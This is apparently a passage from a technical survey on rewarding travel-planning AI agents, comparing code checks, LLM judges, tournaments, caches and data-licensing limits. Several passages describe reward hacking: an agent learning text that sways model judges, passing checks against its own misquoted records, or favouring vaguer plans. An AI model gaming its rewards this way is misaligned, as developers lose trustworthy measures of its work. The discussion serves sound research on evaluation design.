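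Reinforcement learning made the agent more accurate. In a study of 50 real requests, the untrained and fine-tuned models had factual error rates of up to 50%, and reinforcement learning brought the rate below 20%. Annotators who reviewed itineraries from DiDi's live service found 84.42% free of invented facts. The service's overall pass rate, 82.58%, is harder to interpret. Ning and colleagues count an itinerary as correct only if it meets all seven of their criteria, but only 76.62% met the one on personal requirements, so the overall rate should be no higher than 76.62%.

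### Judges and code on the same task

DeepTravel has no variant in which code compares the plan with the records, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using a judge. *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, makes this comparison on 120 rollouts, using the same checklist for both methods. The code's verdict matched the human verdict on 113 rollouts, and the judge's matched on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, at 97.3% agreement against 92.2%, but a task has several items and one wrong item can change its verdict. The judge had to work from screenshots while the code read the application's exact state, so some of the gap is due to the judge's weaker evidence rather than to mistakes in reading it.

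Agreement rates can also mislead when both checkers reject most answers. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a code-based check of whether an answer is grounded in tool results with a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that reads the full tool log. The two agree on 77.6% of 1,917 rollouts. But the code accepts only 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so two checkers accepting answers at random at those rates would agree 75.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.09.

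The paper attributes the difference to the judge treating the code's check as necessary but not sufficient, but this is inconsistent with the paper's own numbers. If every answer the judge accepted had also passed the code's check, the two would have agreed 85.5% of the time. They agreed 77.6% of the time, which means that only about 2.5% of answers passed both checks and that the code rejected roughly 60% of the answers the judge accepted. The two checkers seem to measure different things, and the comparison doesn't establish which is closer to the truth.

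The same caution applies to *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains tool-using agents partly on a judge's verdicts. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, agreed with human labels on 83% of verdicts about faithfulness, and *ParaAgent* concludes that it is reliable enough for training. But the test used 100 "gold" rollouts, which are presumably mostly good. If 83 of them were faithful, a judge that accepted every rollout would also reach 83% agreement. A more informative test would include many unfaithful rollouts and report how many the judge caught.

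### Checking evidence before scoring

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a more careful way to use a language model on records. Its system, SAURON, built at Scale AI, grades personal-assistant agents against lists of criteria. In one example, a user asks the assistant to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data the agent retrieved.

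SAURON handles this criterion in four steps:

1. A language model called the investigator searches the saved files and the tool log. It finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
2. It submits each finding as a claim, together with the exact location of the source.
3. A separate component retrieves the source again and checks the claim. Code compares exact values. For claims that need interpretation, such as that the report blames one-off purchases for the overspending, a fresh model call receives only the claim and the cited passage.
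4. The investigator proposes a verdict, which SAURON accepts only if the verified claims support it.

The investigator can overlook evidence, but it can't base a verdict on a number it misremembered. If it runs out of budget, the remaining criteria count as unmet. This rule is reasonable in an audit, but in training it would penalize the agent for the investigator's limits.

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 2,586 human-labeled criteria from 100 episodes. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, it reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the best of four existing verifiers. F1 is high only if a checker finds most of the unmet criteria and raises few false alarms. In a second test, the researchers planted faults in rollouts, including fabricated claims and actions that silently failed. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of clean rollouts. Gandalf caught 74%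 even when it had the full tool log, so giving a judge the records does not ensure that it uses them well. Another judge, Autorubric, caught 84% but also flagged 13% of clean rollouts.

F1 did not change when a language model, rather than code, compared exact values, which weakens the case for code. Removing the separate check on interpretive claims lowered F1 by 0.03. Exact claims were rare in this test, but the researchers also note that the model handled them well. So a strong 2026 model given one claim and one short passage can probably compare two prices about as well as code. DeepTravel's verifier was an older model and had the harder task of comparing a whole itinerary with a whole tool response.

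SAURON's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 criteria. All but three of these differences came from how the criterion was read rather than from what the evidence showed. In 34 cases, SAURON rejected work over the criterion's literal wording or a single subclause, although the annotators were satisfied overall. Clearer criteria might prevent many of these errors.

No one has yet trained an agent on SAURON's verdicts. Sanayei and colleagues warn that an agent could learn to write text that sways the model-based checks. Their planted faults do not test for this. Grading is also expensive, at $298 for the 100 episodes, or about $3 each. DeepTravel trained on 500 requests with eight rollouts per request, so grading one pass through its training data would cost about $12,000 at that price. Code that looks up the same facts in a local database costs almost nothing to run.

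### Scoring the quality of a trip

Reading records more accurately doesn't help with judging matters of taste. Qu and colleagues analyzed more than 300,000 requests made to Trip.com in one month and found that only 22.4% of users ticked items on a detailed checklist of constraints. Another 39.3% gave only destinations and a duration, and 38.3% wrote a free-form request. Most users therefore state few requirements that code can test directly, and many valid plans would differ mainly in quality.

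Their evaluator, TripScore, first checks feasibility with code and then scores quality:

$$R = S_{\text{format}} + S_{\text{common}} + w_3\,\bar{S}_{\text{soft}} + w_4\,\bar{S}_{\text{pref}}$$

A plan earns points for quality only if it passes the checks in the first two terms. A plan that fails a format check, for example by naming a hotel that isn't in the data or giving the wrong departure time, gets −3. A plan with a valid format that breaks a commonsense rule, for example by visiting an attraction when it is closed, gets 0. A plan that passes both checks starts at 2 and earns more for quality, so an infeasible plan always scores below a feasible one, however appealing it is.

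The soft-quality score is a weighted average of seven measures. A language model rates two of them, the coverage of famous landmarks and the variety of attractions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Code computes the other five. One is the share of days with 4 to 10 hours of activities, and others penalize needless hotel changes, repeated attractions and long trips between consecutive sights.

Code also computes the preference score, which covers budget, pace, physical effort and types of attraction. Some of its checks are crude. For example, it tests a budget preference by the hotel's star rating, so a "cost-effective" trip needs hotels with at most two stars, whatever their price. For free-form requests, a language model instead rates how well the plan fulfils the request as a whole.

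### Fitting the weights to experts

To set the weights, Qu and colleagues asked 203 travel professionals to choose between pairs of feasible itineraries. Three experts judged each of 1,468 pairs, and the majority choice was used. The researchers then tried combinations of values for 13 weights and kept the combination that best matched the experts' choices. Pace and short distances between sights received the largest soft-quality weights, at 0.7 each, while famous landmarks received 0.1.

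The resulting score agrees with the experts on 60.29% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The experts agreed with one another only 71.69% of the time, so no evaluator could come close to 100%. Adjusting for this, Qu and colleagues conclude that TripScore reaches 82.1% of the human ceiling. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin flip would reach 66% by the same formula.

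They also compared TripScore with plain LLM judges. The table shows agreement with the experts, counting a tie as wrong.

| Language model | Judge scores each plan alone (%) | Judge compares both plans (%) | TripScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.6 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 54.5 | 56.5 |

Judges that score plans one at a time do badly mostly because they often give both plans in a pair the same score. Excluding ties raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement from 51.2% to 61.2%. Judges that compare the two plans side by side come within one to three and a half points of TripScore. This difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 95% interval for TripScore's agreement runs from 53% to 67%. TripScore has not been shown to choose between plans better than a good judge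 does. Its practical advantage is that it scores each plan once and a developer can inspect its weights.

### Training on rules alone

Qu and colleagues trained on rules alone because the agent might exploit the language model's ratings and because rules run faster. A third reason to do so is that GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose eight valid plans earn identical scores from the rules, and the language model rates one of them a single step higher for its landmarks. That raises the plan's reward by less than 0.01, yet its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it were the only valid plan in the group. Giving the language model's rating a small weight therefore doesn't limit its influence when the other terms are equal, which happens more often as the agent improves.

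The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B to imitate GPT-5.4 plans that had passed the feasibility checks. They then trained one version to imitate those of its own plans that the evaluator scored highest, and trained another using GRPO with the rule-based reward. Experts compared each version's plans with GPT-5.4's on requests for which both plans were feasible, and the researchers kept only unanimous verdicts.

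| Qwen3-14B version | GPT-5.4's win rate, minimal requests (%) | GPT-5.4's win rate, free-form requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.1 | 78.5 |
| Copied GPT-5.4's plans | 54.9 | 61.4 |
| Then copied its own best plans | 50.4 | 56.1 |
| GRPO on rules | 47.7 | 51.3 |

After GRPO, the experts had no statistically significant preference between the two models. But most of the improvement came from copying GPT-5.4, and the evidence for the rest comes from a single training run. The comparison also leaves out infeasible plans, so it doesn't show everything the model learned from the rules. GRPO raised the share of free-form plans that passed the format checks from 85.4% to 90.3%.

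In a larger production test, Trip.com compared the trained model with the commercial model it had been using, over about 539,000 itineraries. Users accepted 16.1% of the trained model's plans and 7.35% of the commercial model's, and Trip.com has since replaced the commercial model completely. Qu and colleagues don't name the commercial model. The trained model differed from it in training data and fine-tuning as well as in the reward, so the test supports the combination of these changes but provides little evidence about the rules in particular.

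The same rules can also improve plans after training, when a user requests one. In LLM-Modulo, a language model drafts a plan, code lists the problems, and the model revises the plan, here for up to three rounds. With GPT-5.4, this method got the highest TripScore rewards, 2.36 on minimal requests and 3.13 on free-form ones, compared with 1.87 and 2.20 for the GRPO-trained model. But it took 103 to 107 seconds per plan, while the trained model took 14 to 15. A travel website has reason to prefer the faster model, but a user planning an expensive holiday might accept a two-minute wait. With the untrained Qwen3-14B, LLM-Modulo got only −0.29 and 0.27, so the method needs a model that can fix the problems the code lists.

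### Where rules stop being enough

Rules measure free-form planning much less well. Qu and colleagues used only feasible plans to rank all their systems by the full score, by the rules alone and by the language model's ratings alone. Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for the reverse order, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for the same order.

| | Minimal requests | Free-form requests |
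|---|---|---|
| Quality points available above the gate | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Share of those points from a language model | 10% | 63% |
| τ between the full score and rules alone | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| τ between the full score and language-model ratings alone | 0.60 | 0.88 |

On free-form requests, the rules alone can't be used to tell which system is better by the full score. Leaving out just the rating for fulfilling the request lowers τ to 0.01. This result follows partly from the scoring design, because the language model supplies most of the points on these requests, but the large weight on fulfilment came from the experts' choices.

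Experts still found that training on rules improved free-form plans, probably because the model had already learned to follow requests by copying GPT-5.4, and the rules then made its plans more orderly without undoing this. On feasible free-form plans, the trained model scored slightly above GPT-5.4 on the rules (1.91 against 1.88) and slightly below it on the language model's ratings (2.11 against 2.15). These rules would not correct a model that started out ignoring what users wrote, so developers who train on rules should still test with a language model judge or with people.

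Turning requests into rules is hard. Qu and colleagues tried a system in which a language model translates each request into formal constraints for a solver. One user wanted to visit Beijing, had a meeting all day and hoped to rest on Thursday. The translation required visits to attractions named "Meeting" and "Rest", which do not exist. Another user asked for "Jiuzhaigou hotels", and the solver searched for a hotel with exactly that name. A third wanted to spend the night on a train. The translation required a train that leaves after 23:00 or arrives before 06:00, which excludes an ordinary sleeper from 20:00 to 08:00. With GPT-5.4 as translator, only 1.8% of the system's plans for free-form requests passed the format checks, compared with 58% for minimal requests.

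These failures come from the translation, not the lookups. Once a language model has correctly translated "spend the night on a train" into a journey that covers most of the hours between midnight and 06:00, code can check that journey against a timetable.

### Comparing plans instead of scoring them

A judge that has to assess fit may do better by comparing plans than by scoring each one separately. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that as an agent improves, a judge's scores for its plans bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When they scored the same rollouts repeatedly, the random variation in each score was about as large as the differences between rollouts. GRPO then scales this noise up to full-sized updates. The many ties in TripScore's test of single-plan judges suggest the same problem.

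Their method, ArenaRL, holds a tournament within each group. The agent writes one plan with random sampling switched off, and the judge compares every other plan with it to produce a provisional ranking. Plans then meet in knockout rounds, with the top seed against the bottom seed, so that the best plans don't eliminate each other early. The judge considers each pair twice in opposite orders, because language models tend to favour one position. The final rank, counted from 0 for the winner, becomes the reward:

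$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

For a group of *N* plans, the knockout takes 2(*N* − 1) pairings. With eight plans that is 14, compared with 28 if every plan is paired with every other. Agents trained with the knockout scored 32.5% on the Open-Travel benchmark, slightly below the 32.9% for agents trained with all pairings.

*ArenaFlow* extends this tournament in two ways. After each match, the judge identifies the steps that decided it, and training reinforces those steps more strongly when they belong to a highly ranked plan. The judge also writes reusable strategies, such as checking whether a park's ticket includes the cable car. The system stores these strategies, tracks which ones help and adds the three most suitable to the agent's prompt.

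Open-Travel has 250 test requests, including routes with several stops, day trips and transport comparisons. Two LLM judges compare each of an agent's answers with one from a strong commercial model, and the agent's score is the share of decided comparisons it wins. All the agents below use Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Open-Travel win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4 |
| GRPO, judge scores each answer | 16.4 |
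| Pref-GRPO, judge compares every pair of answers | 32.2 |
| ArenaRL, no fine-tuning first | 35.9 |
| ArenaRL, after fine-tuning | 41.8 |
| ArenaFlow, no fine-tuning first | 55.4 |

Training on single scores brought no improvement on average, while training on comparisons doubled the win rate. Pref-GRPO gives the cleanest evidence, because its judge sees only the final answers, as in ordinary GRPO. In ArenaRL and ArenaFlow, the judge also assesses the tool calls, which the test rewards too. A tournament adds a moderate number of language-model calls. For eight groups of 16 rollouts, ArenaFlow needs 248 calls, compared with 128 for single scores and 960 for comparing every pair.

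Much of ArenaFlow's lead over ArenaRL comes from its stored strategies. Without them, its win rate falls to 41.2%, so the agent benefits from better instructions as well as a better reward.

A more serious doubt is whether these scores reflect better trips or only a better fit to LLM judges. Qwen3-Max, the training judge, is also one of the two test judges. *ArenaFlow* also reports a win rate of 56.8% when the training judge was GPT-5, which comes from a different family than either test judge, so the gain doesn't depend on using the same model in training and testing. It could still depend on preferences that language models share, and TripScore's experts agreed with even the best comparative judge on only 60% of pairs.

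The results also don't show that the facts in the plans are right. Under its instructions, the judge gives 60% of the weight to the tool calls and 40% to the answer, which it rates for relevance, feasibility, detail and clarity. It is told to consult the retrieved information, but there is no separate score for accuracy and no accuracy check that a plan must pass. A plan with a wrong fare can win if it is more detailed, and an invented detail may even help it win.

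### Combining code and judges

A tournament also ranks plans only against each other, so in a group of eight, the top plan gets an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, whether all eight are excellent or all eight include flights that don't exist. Code can reject all eight, but it can't rank two valid plans. This suggests running the code first and having the judge compare only the plans that pass.

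*VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that combine structured tools with document search, evaluates agents in a similar order. It reruns the agent's tool calls and compares the responses with the expected ones. It uses a judge for this comparison only if the result is inconclusive, for example because the formats differ. If the agent retrieved the right information, a judge decides whether the final answer is grounded in it and correct. Code separately checks that the agent used no forbidden source.

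A system that uses a judge also needs a rule for when the judge fails. *HyperMCTS* gives a shopping plan 0.5 if the judge's response is unreadable or the call fails. In GRPO training, if the other seven plans in a group of eight earned 0, that plan would receive the largest advantage possible in a group of that size. As with a failed lookup, it would be safer to repeat the call and leave the plan out if the judge fails again.

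For the Charlotte trip, a combined reward could give 0 to every plan that fails a check and between 0.8 and 1 to the rest, according to the judge's ranking. If three of eight plans pass and earn 0.8, 0.9 and 1, their advantages are 1.05, 1.28 and 1.51, and each invalid plan gets −0.77. Validity then affects the advantages most, and the judge only changes the order among valid plans. But when all eight plans pass, the judge alone determines the update. Ordinary GRPO divides by the rewards' small standard deviation, so rewards between 0.8 and 1 become advantages between −1.53 and +1.53. Dr. GRPO skips that division and would keep the advantages between −0.1 and +0.1. Neither TripScore nor ArenaFlow tests this combination.

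## Live services, caches and frozen databases as the source of facts

A program that checks plans against records can get those records from a live service, a cache or a frozen database. A live service, such as an airline's fare API, answers each query with its current data. A cache saves those answers and returns the saved copy when the same query comes again. A frozen database, such as TravelPlanner's, is a copy that never changes.

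| | Live service | Cache | Frozen database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Current | As old as the refresh rule allows | Dates from when the developers built it |
| Repeatability | The same query can return different answers | The same answer until the next refresh | Always the same answer |
| Cost | A fee or a wait for every call | A fee or a wait for new queries only | Expensive to build, almost free to query |
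| Rate limits | Apply to every call | Apply to new queries and refreshes | None |
| Typical failure | Timeouts and outages | No saved answer for a new query | Missing or outdated records |

A frozen database can start as a cache. Xie and colleagues got TravelPlanner's driving times by querying Google's distance service and saving the results. They kept the data fixed so that every agent they tested would see the same information. Fixed data also keeps rewards fair in training.

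### One copy of the data for each group

GRPO treats any difference in reward between rollouts for the same task as a difference in how well the agent did. Suppose eight rollouts for the Charlotte trip produce equally good plans that cost 1,780 dollars, just within the 1,800-dollar budget. The airline then raises the fare by 40 dollars. If the software looks up prices for four plans before the increase and for the other four after it, the first four earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so training makes the last four plans less likely even though they are no worse than the first four. An evenly split group also produces the largest update, according to Bay and Yearick's result.

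Even if the reward checks each plan against the fares that the agent saw, an agent that searches after the fare increase has a harder task, because it must save 20 dollars that the earlier rollouts didn't have to. GRPO would penalize that rollout as if the agent had planned worse. All eight rollouts therefore need the same copy of the data, both for the agent's searches and for the reward. A frozen database guarantees this, but a cache does so only if no record changes while the group is running.

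### DeepTravel's sandbox

Ning and colleagues trained DeepTravel in a sandbox that caches data from real services. The agent's six tools use DiDi's business travel service for flights, trains and hotels, its map service for routes and places, and an outside company for web search. When the agent makes a new query, the sandbox calls the real service and saves the answer. The sandbox refreshes saved answers every 24 hours.

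The cache avoids the services' limits on queries per second and their inconsistent results. It also supports experience replay, in which training returns to requests that the agent failed on all eight attempts. Ning and colleagues write that the cache lets the agent meet the earlier tool responses again under identical conditions, but this can't always be true with a daily refresh. Training the 32-billion-parameter agent took about 30 hours per hundred steps, so a request that returned 80 or more steps later would come with new data. That does little harm, because the eight new attempts form their own group and can share the new data. A refresh in the middle of a group would be worse. This could easily happen at about 18 minutes per step, but developers can prevent it by keeping a group's records fixed until every plan in it has a reward.

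During one epoch, meaning one pass through 500 training requests, the agent made 12,883 tool calls:

| Tool | Calls |
|---|---|
| Route planning | 3,267 |
| Web search | 3,014 |
| Place search | 2,657 |
| Train search | 1,835 |
| Hotel search | 1,211 |
| Flight search | 899 |

Nearly a quarter of the calls were web searches. These return pages of text rather than typed fields, so caching makes their results repeatable, but code still can't easily check them.

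It is unclear how much data the sandbox holds. The DeepTravel paper lists 117,844 cached items in a table but says in the text that the sandbox caches "about one million", and it doesn't explain the difference. One figure may count saved responses and the other the individual flights, hotels and places in them.

Ning and colleagues also trained an agent on the live services. Its tool calls succeeded less often than in the sandbox, the success rate was unstable, and the reward did not clearly improve. This is the most direct evidence that live data can hold back the training of a travel agent. However, calls to live services fail more often than calls to the cache, and their answers also change from one rollout to the next. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences hindered training.

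### How many lookups a reward needs

DeepTravel's reward makes no lookups of its own, because its verifiers read the responses that the agent already received. With eight rollouts for each of 500 requests, an epoch produces 4,000 plans. If each plan has 15 facts and each fact needs one call, a reward that looked up every fact independently would make 60,000 calls, almost five times as many as the agent makes. At a limit of five calls per second, the agent's calls would take 43 minutes and the reward's would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

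The real number could be much lower. One flight search returns the flight number, times and fare together. Plans for the same trip also overlap, and *TVCACHE* (2026), a caching system for training agents, exploits the many repeated calls among parallel rollouts for one task. Reusing the agent's own tool records saves the most calls. If they already contain 12 of the 15 facts, the reward needs only 12,000 new calls per epoch. Those calls are worth making because the agent is most likely to have invented the facts it never looked up.

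The software should save these records directly from the tools. If it took them from the agent's text, the agent could misquote a fare and then pass the check against its own misquotation.

### Queries that the cache hasn't seen

Caches work best when developers can predict the queries. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) trains an agent to detect misinformation in image-text pairs. Before training, GPT-5-mini works through each example five times while the software saves every tool's output. Training then needs no live calls, and the time per example falls from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds. The cache looks up each output using only the example and the tool's name, which is enough when the tools analyze that example's image and text. A flight search also depends on the cities and the date, so five runs would probably miss many of the searches that a travel-planning agent tries.

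*CacheRL* (Islam, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) uses a cache that looks first for an identical call, then for a similar one, and otherwise returns the best result it has. Islam, Thakur and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost of a rollout from dollars to fractions of a cent. However, an agent can fail because the cache gave it the wrong information. To limit this, their reward combines an LLM judge's score for the answer with automatic measures of the tool calls, and it gives the judge less weight when the cache had no exact match. Performance fell by 17.2% when they removed this adjustment.

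Approximate matches are riskier for prices. A search for flights on 5 March might return cached fares for 6 March. If the reward then uses the correct record for 5 March, it penalizes the agent for the cache's error. If it uses the record the agent received, it accepts a wrong fare. DeepTravel avoids this by calling the real service for every new query. When that is impossible, the tool should report that it has no data instead of returning a similar record.

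A simple cache also works only if calls don't affect one another. Searches don't, but booking the last room in a hotel changes what the next search should return. *TVCACHE* therefore reuses a result only if the sandbox is in exactly the same state as when the tool first produced it. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) runs the tools instead of saving their answers. It has 20 tool servers, gives each rollout a separate session and resets the servers to the same starting state. The agent can then run into an expired coupon or an insufficient balance, which a fixed set of saved answers would miss. For an agent that only searches and writes an itinerary, a simple cache is usually enough.

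### Failed calls

Wu and colleagues tested how failed calls affect training when the data stay the same. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TravelPlanner and made its tool calls fail at random, with a message that the tool was unavailable. They then tested the trained agents without failures. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference to the final pass rate. At 10%, the agent learned more slowly and less steadily, and its final pass rate was clearly lower.

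If the agent makes about nine calls per rollout, as in Wu and colleagues' example rollouts, 37% of rollouts include at least one failed call at a 5% failure rate, and 61% do at a 10% rate. So the agent learned well even when more than a third of its rollouts included a failure. It probably coped because it could see the error message and repeat the call. Failed calls alone may therefore not explain DeepTravel's trouble with live services, unless more than 5% of the live calls failed.

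These failures affected only the agent's own calls, while the reward still came from a local database that always responded. The same failure rate in the reward's calls would probably do more harm, because the agent can't see those failures or retry the calls. If each of 15 lookups fails 5% of the time, 54% of plans have at least one failed lookup.

Counting failed lookups as wrong facts would also teach the agent to leave facts out. If 5% of lookups fail, a valid plan with 10 facts passes 60% of the time and one with 20 facts passes 36% of the time. The agent would get more reward for vaguer plans, even though the failures are random. A "could not check" verdict avoids the false penalty, but leaving every affected rollout out of the update would discard more than half of the 20-fact plans.

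Retries are a better first step. Three attempts per lookup would reduce the share of affected plans from 54% to about 0.2% if failures were independent. Failures during an outage are not independent, and if the service is rejecting calls because of a rate limit, immediate retries make the problem worse. In their survey of how developers run reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues describe WebSailor-V2, a web-research agent that combines retries with caching, limits on its own call rate and backup sources. In GRPO training, if a backup source's prices differ from the main source's, the software should use the backup for the whole group or not at all.

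### Old records

TravelPlanner's flight records are from March 2022, but their age doesn't directly affect the reward, because the agent and the checker read the same records. A plan that correctly quotes a 2022 fare passes. An agent can learn to compare flights and add up costs just as well from old prices as from new ones.

A reward can mark a correct price as wrong when it uses older records than the agent does. Suppose the agent searches a live service and finds a fare of 215 dollars, while the reward uses yesterday's cached fare of 180. The agent fails the price check even though it reported the current price. For training, it would be better for both to use yesterday's fare. For a real customer, having the current price matters more than having matching records, so the software should check the live price again just before booking.

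Facts also go out of date at different speeds. A fare can change within hours, a museum's opening hours may change a few times a year, and its coordinates almost never change. DeepTravel's 24-hour cycle is a reasonable compromise, but a separate refresh interval for each kind of fact would reduce calls and keep fares fresher.

A more indirect risk of frozen data is that the agent overfits to it. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained repeatedly against one frozen simulator earned rising rewards in training while their performance on held-out tests fell. More varied simulated responses reduced the problem. A travel database is simpler than a simulator, but an agent could still memorize which hotel in a city is cheap and allows pets. A memorized price passes the check just as a looked-up one does, because both match the record. Refreshing a cache makes memorized fares unreliable. Developers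 with a frozen database could get a similar effect by changing the prices between epochs, as long as they also recalculate the budgets.

### A Brooklyn flat in Detroit

A plan can perfectly match the records it is checked against and still be wrong about the world. In their ICML 2026 slides, Bui and colleagues show a plan that HiMAP-Travel wrote for five people spending a week in three Michigan cities. For the first two nights, in Detroit, it books a flat called "Cozy 1 Bedroom In The Heart Of Fort Greene". Fort Greene is a neighbourhood in Brooklyn, New York, about 800 km away. In Grand Rapids, it puts the group in an apartment called "10 Minutes From Manhattan".

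The agent found these bookings in TravelPlanner's database. Xie and colleagues took the lodgings from a public Airbnb dataset and assigned them to cities at random, so the database lists the Fort Greene flat in Detroit. The location check uses the same database and accepts the booking. The plan does break another of TravelPlanner's rules, by sending the group to the same restaurant for breakfast on each of the first three days, but the flat would still pass the location check if the restaurants were different.

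In TravelPlanner, these errors are deliberate and harmless as long as everyone treats the database as a fictional world. Wu and colleagues, however, describe all its entries as data from real-world APIs, despite its partly random fares and locations. In their prompt, they also tell the agent to treat all tool outputs as "authoritative and complete". This is good advice within the benchmark because it discourages the agent from making things up. But an agent that kept the habit with real services would not question a listing with the wrong city, even when the name reveals the mistake.

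An LLM judge working from memory might well flag that Fort Greene is in Brooklyn. If it lowered the reward because of this, it would penalize a plan that is correct according to TravelPlanner's data. With real data, though, a conflict between a model's memory and a record could be a useful warning. The software could then look the fact up elsewhere and leave the reward unchanged until it had an answer.

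### Errors shared by the agent and the reward

When the agent and the reward use the same source, the check can catch invented facts and copying errors, but not errors in the source. Suppose 2% of a source's records are wrong and the errors are independent. If the agent copies 15 facts correctly into each plan, every plan passes the record checks, but about 26% contain at least one false fact.

The true share may be higher, because agents don't choose records at random. Suppose 1% of hotel prices are missing a digit, so that a 140-dollar room is listed at 14 dollars. In about 33% of cities with 40 hotels, at least one hotel will have this error, and an agent that always books the cheapest hotel will choose a wrongly priced one. The false price also makes it easier to meet the budget, so training reinforces the choice.

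A second source can expose such errors, but a checker that failed every plan on which the two sources disagree would penalize many correct plans. If the second source is also wrong about 2% of facts, independently of the first, the two disagree on about 4% of facts. At that rate, 45% of plans with 15 facts contain at least one disagreement, and the first source is right in about half of the disagreements. The checker would also penalize the agent for errors the agent could not detect, unless the agent could search both sources.

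It makes more sense to compare the sources before training and correct or remove the records on which they disagree. Looking up each of DeepTravel's 117,844 cached items once would take about twice as many lookups as an epoch of the fully independent reward. Developers would need to do this only once for a frozen copy. For a cache that is refreshed daily, they could focus on the records that do the most damage when wrong, such as unusually low prices and places far from their listed city.

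The second source also has to be independent. Two travel websites may get their fares from the same supplier, and two map services may copy opening hours from the same outdated web page. If the shared source is wrong, both will give the same wrong answer. Developers can look for such errors by having people check a small random sample of plans directly with the hotels and museums. Zhang and colleagues describe WMRL, a related method for research agents that trains mostly on simulated feedback but keeps a small stream of real executions to correct bias in the simulated rewards. A travel system could likewise use cached records for most rewards and a few real checks to estimate how often those records are wrong.

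## Facts that no structured API supplies

Live services, caches and frozen databases all depend on a source that returns a fact as a typed field. Some facts in a travel plan have no such source, and others have one whose owner restricts who can use it or prohibits using it in training.

A program can get some facts from open data that anyone may copy, a paid API that anyone can sign up for, or a partner-only API that requires a contract. Other facts appear only on web pages, as text or pictures, and some have never been recorded.

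| Fact | Best available source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Open map data or a paid API | Live traffic, in the open data |
| Opening hours | Paid API, with partial open data | Holiday hours more than a week ahead |
| Flight fares | Paid or partner-only API | Permission to search thousands of times without booking |
| Hotel rates | Paid or partner-only API | The same permission |
| Accessibility | Paid API, with partial open data | Details such as the width of a bathroom door |
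| Queues | Web pages, or a paid forecast of how busy a place is | The wait in minutes |

OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, includes roads, many opening hours and some wheelchair information. *Places Response Fields* shows that Foursquare publishes part of its place data openly and sells other fields. These sources suit training well because a developer can copy them once and keep them fixed, but they contain no fares or room rates.

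### Places and routes

Google charges 20 dollars per 1,000 lookups for the tier that includes opening hours, after 1,000 free ones each month. Routes cost 5 to 15 dollars per 1,000, depending on the tier, and prices fall at high volumes. One pass through DeepTravel's training requests produces 4,000 plans. If each plan needs the hours of five places and the duration of five journeys, the lookups would cost about 430 dollars at the lowest route price.

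The terms of use are a bigger obstacle than the price. Google prohibits customers in the European Economic Area from using its map content to improve AI models, "including to train, test, validate or fine-tune the models". Google (2026) also refers to a prohibition on model training in its service terms for other customers, dated 2 June and since replaced. A reward that depends on opening hours from Google uses them to train a model, so on a plain reading a developer would need a separate agreement. The European wording also covers testing, which would affect benchmarks.

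Google also restricts caching. Under the June terms, customers may store coordinates for up to 30 days and place IDs with no stated time limit, but the terms contain no such exception for opening hours. A frozen database of opening hours from Google would therefore probably break the terms even if nobody trained a model on it.

Google allows similar lookups when an agent helps a real traveller. It sells a grounding service that supplies map data to a language model. Customers may show the resulting answers with links to the sources, but they may not train on those answers. An agent could therefore have better data when helping travellers than its developer could use to compute its rewards.

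Even with permission to use the data, a checker can get a place's actual schedule from Google, including holiday exceptions, only for the next seven days. For a trip three weeks away, it has only the regular hours. If the trip includes a public holiday, the checker should return "could not check" for that day.

Google's *Place Data Fields (New)* includes accessibility options but no field for queues or waiting times. General accessibility data can't show whether a particular wheelchair fits through a hotel's bathroom door or whether the lift will be working that day, so the traveller may have to phone the hotel.

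Google shows waiting times on Maps and Search for places with enough visits, according to its *About popular times, wait times & visit duration data*. SerpApi's *Google Maps Place Results API* offers the contents of Maps pages as structured fields, including one for crowds, but it gets them by scraping, which Google's terms prohibit. BestTime sells hourly forecasts of how busy a venue is, which its *Popular Times API Alternative for Developers* describes as relative. A value of 100 means the venue's busiest hour of the week, so two museums could both score 80 while one has a five-minute queue and the other an hour's wait.

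### Fares and hotel rates

Searching for a fare costs the airline money, and the companies that sell access to fares expect some searches to end in a booking. Duffel, whose API searches and books flights and hotels, expects customers who use its airline contracts to make at least one booking per 1,500 searches (Duffel, *Is there any limit to how many searches I can make*). It charges half a cent for each search beyond that ratio (Duffel, *What is Excess Search*).

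One flight search for each of DeepTravel's 4,000 plans would therefore cost at most 20 dollars in excess fees. But a training run books no flights, and Duffel's *Services agreement* (2023) counts zero orders as one, so the ratio of searches to orders would be 4,000 to 1, and Duffel can cap the searches or suspend the account. The agreement prohibits sham orders, so the developer can't lower the ratio with fake bookings. It also limits use to the customer's own business operations and prohibits copying or downloading any part of the service, which would probably rule out a saved database of fares.

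Other providers are more selective. Skyscanner offers its flight prices only through commercial agreements. It wants established businesses with more than 100,000 visits a month and refuses students and individuals working non-commercially. Its default limit of 100 new live searches a minute would be fast enough, allowing 4,000 searches in 40 minutes. Booking.com recommends its API for "Managed Affiliate Partners", according to its *Demand API* page.

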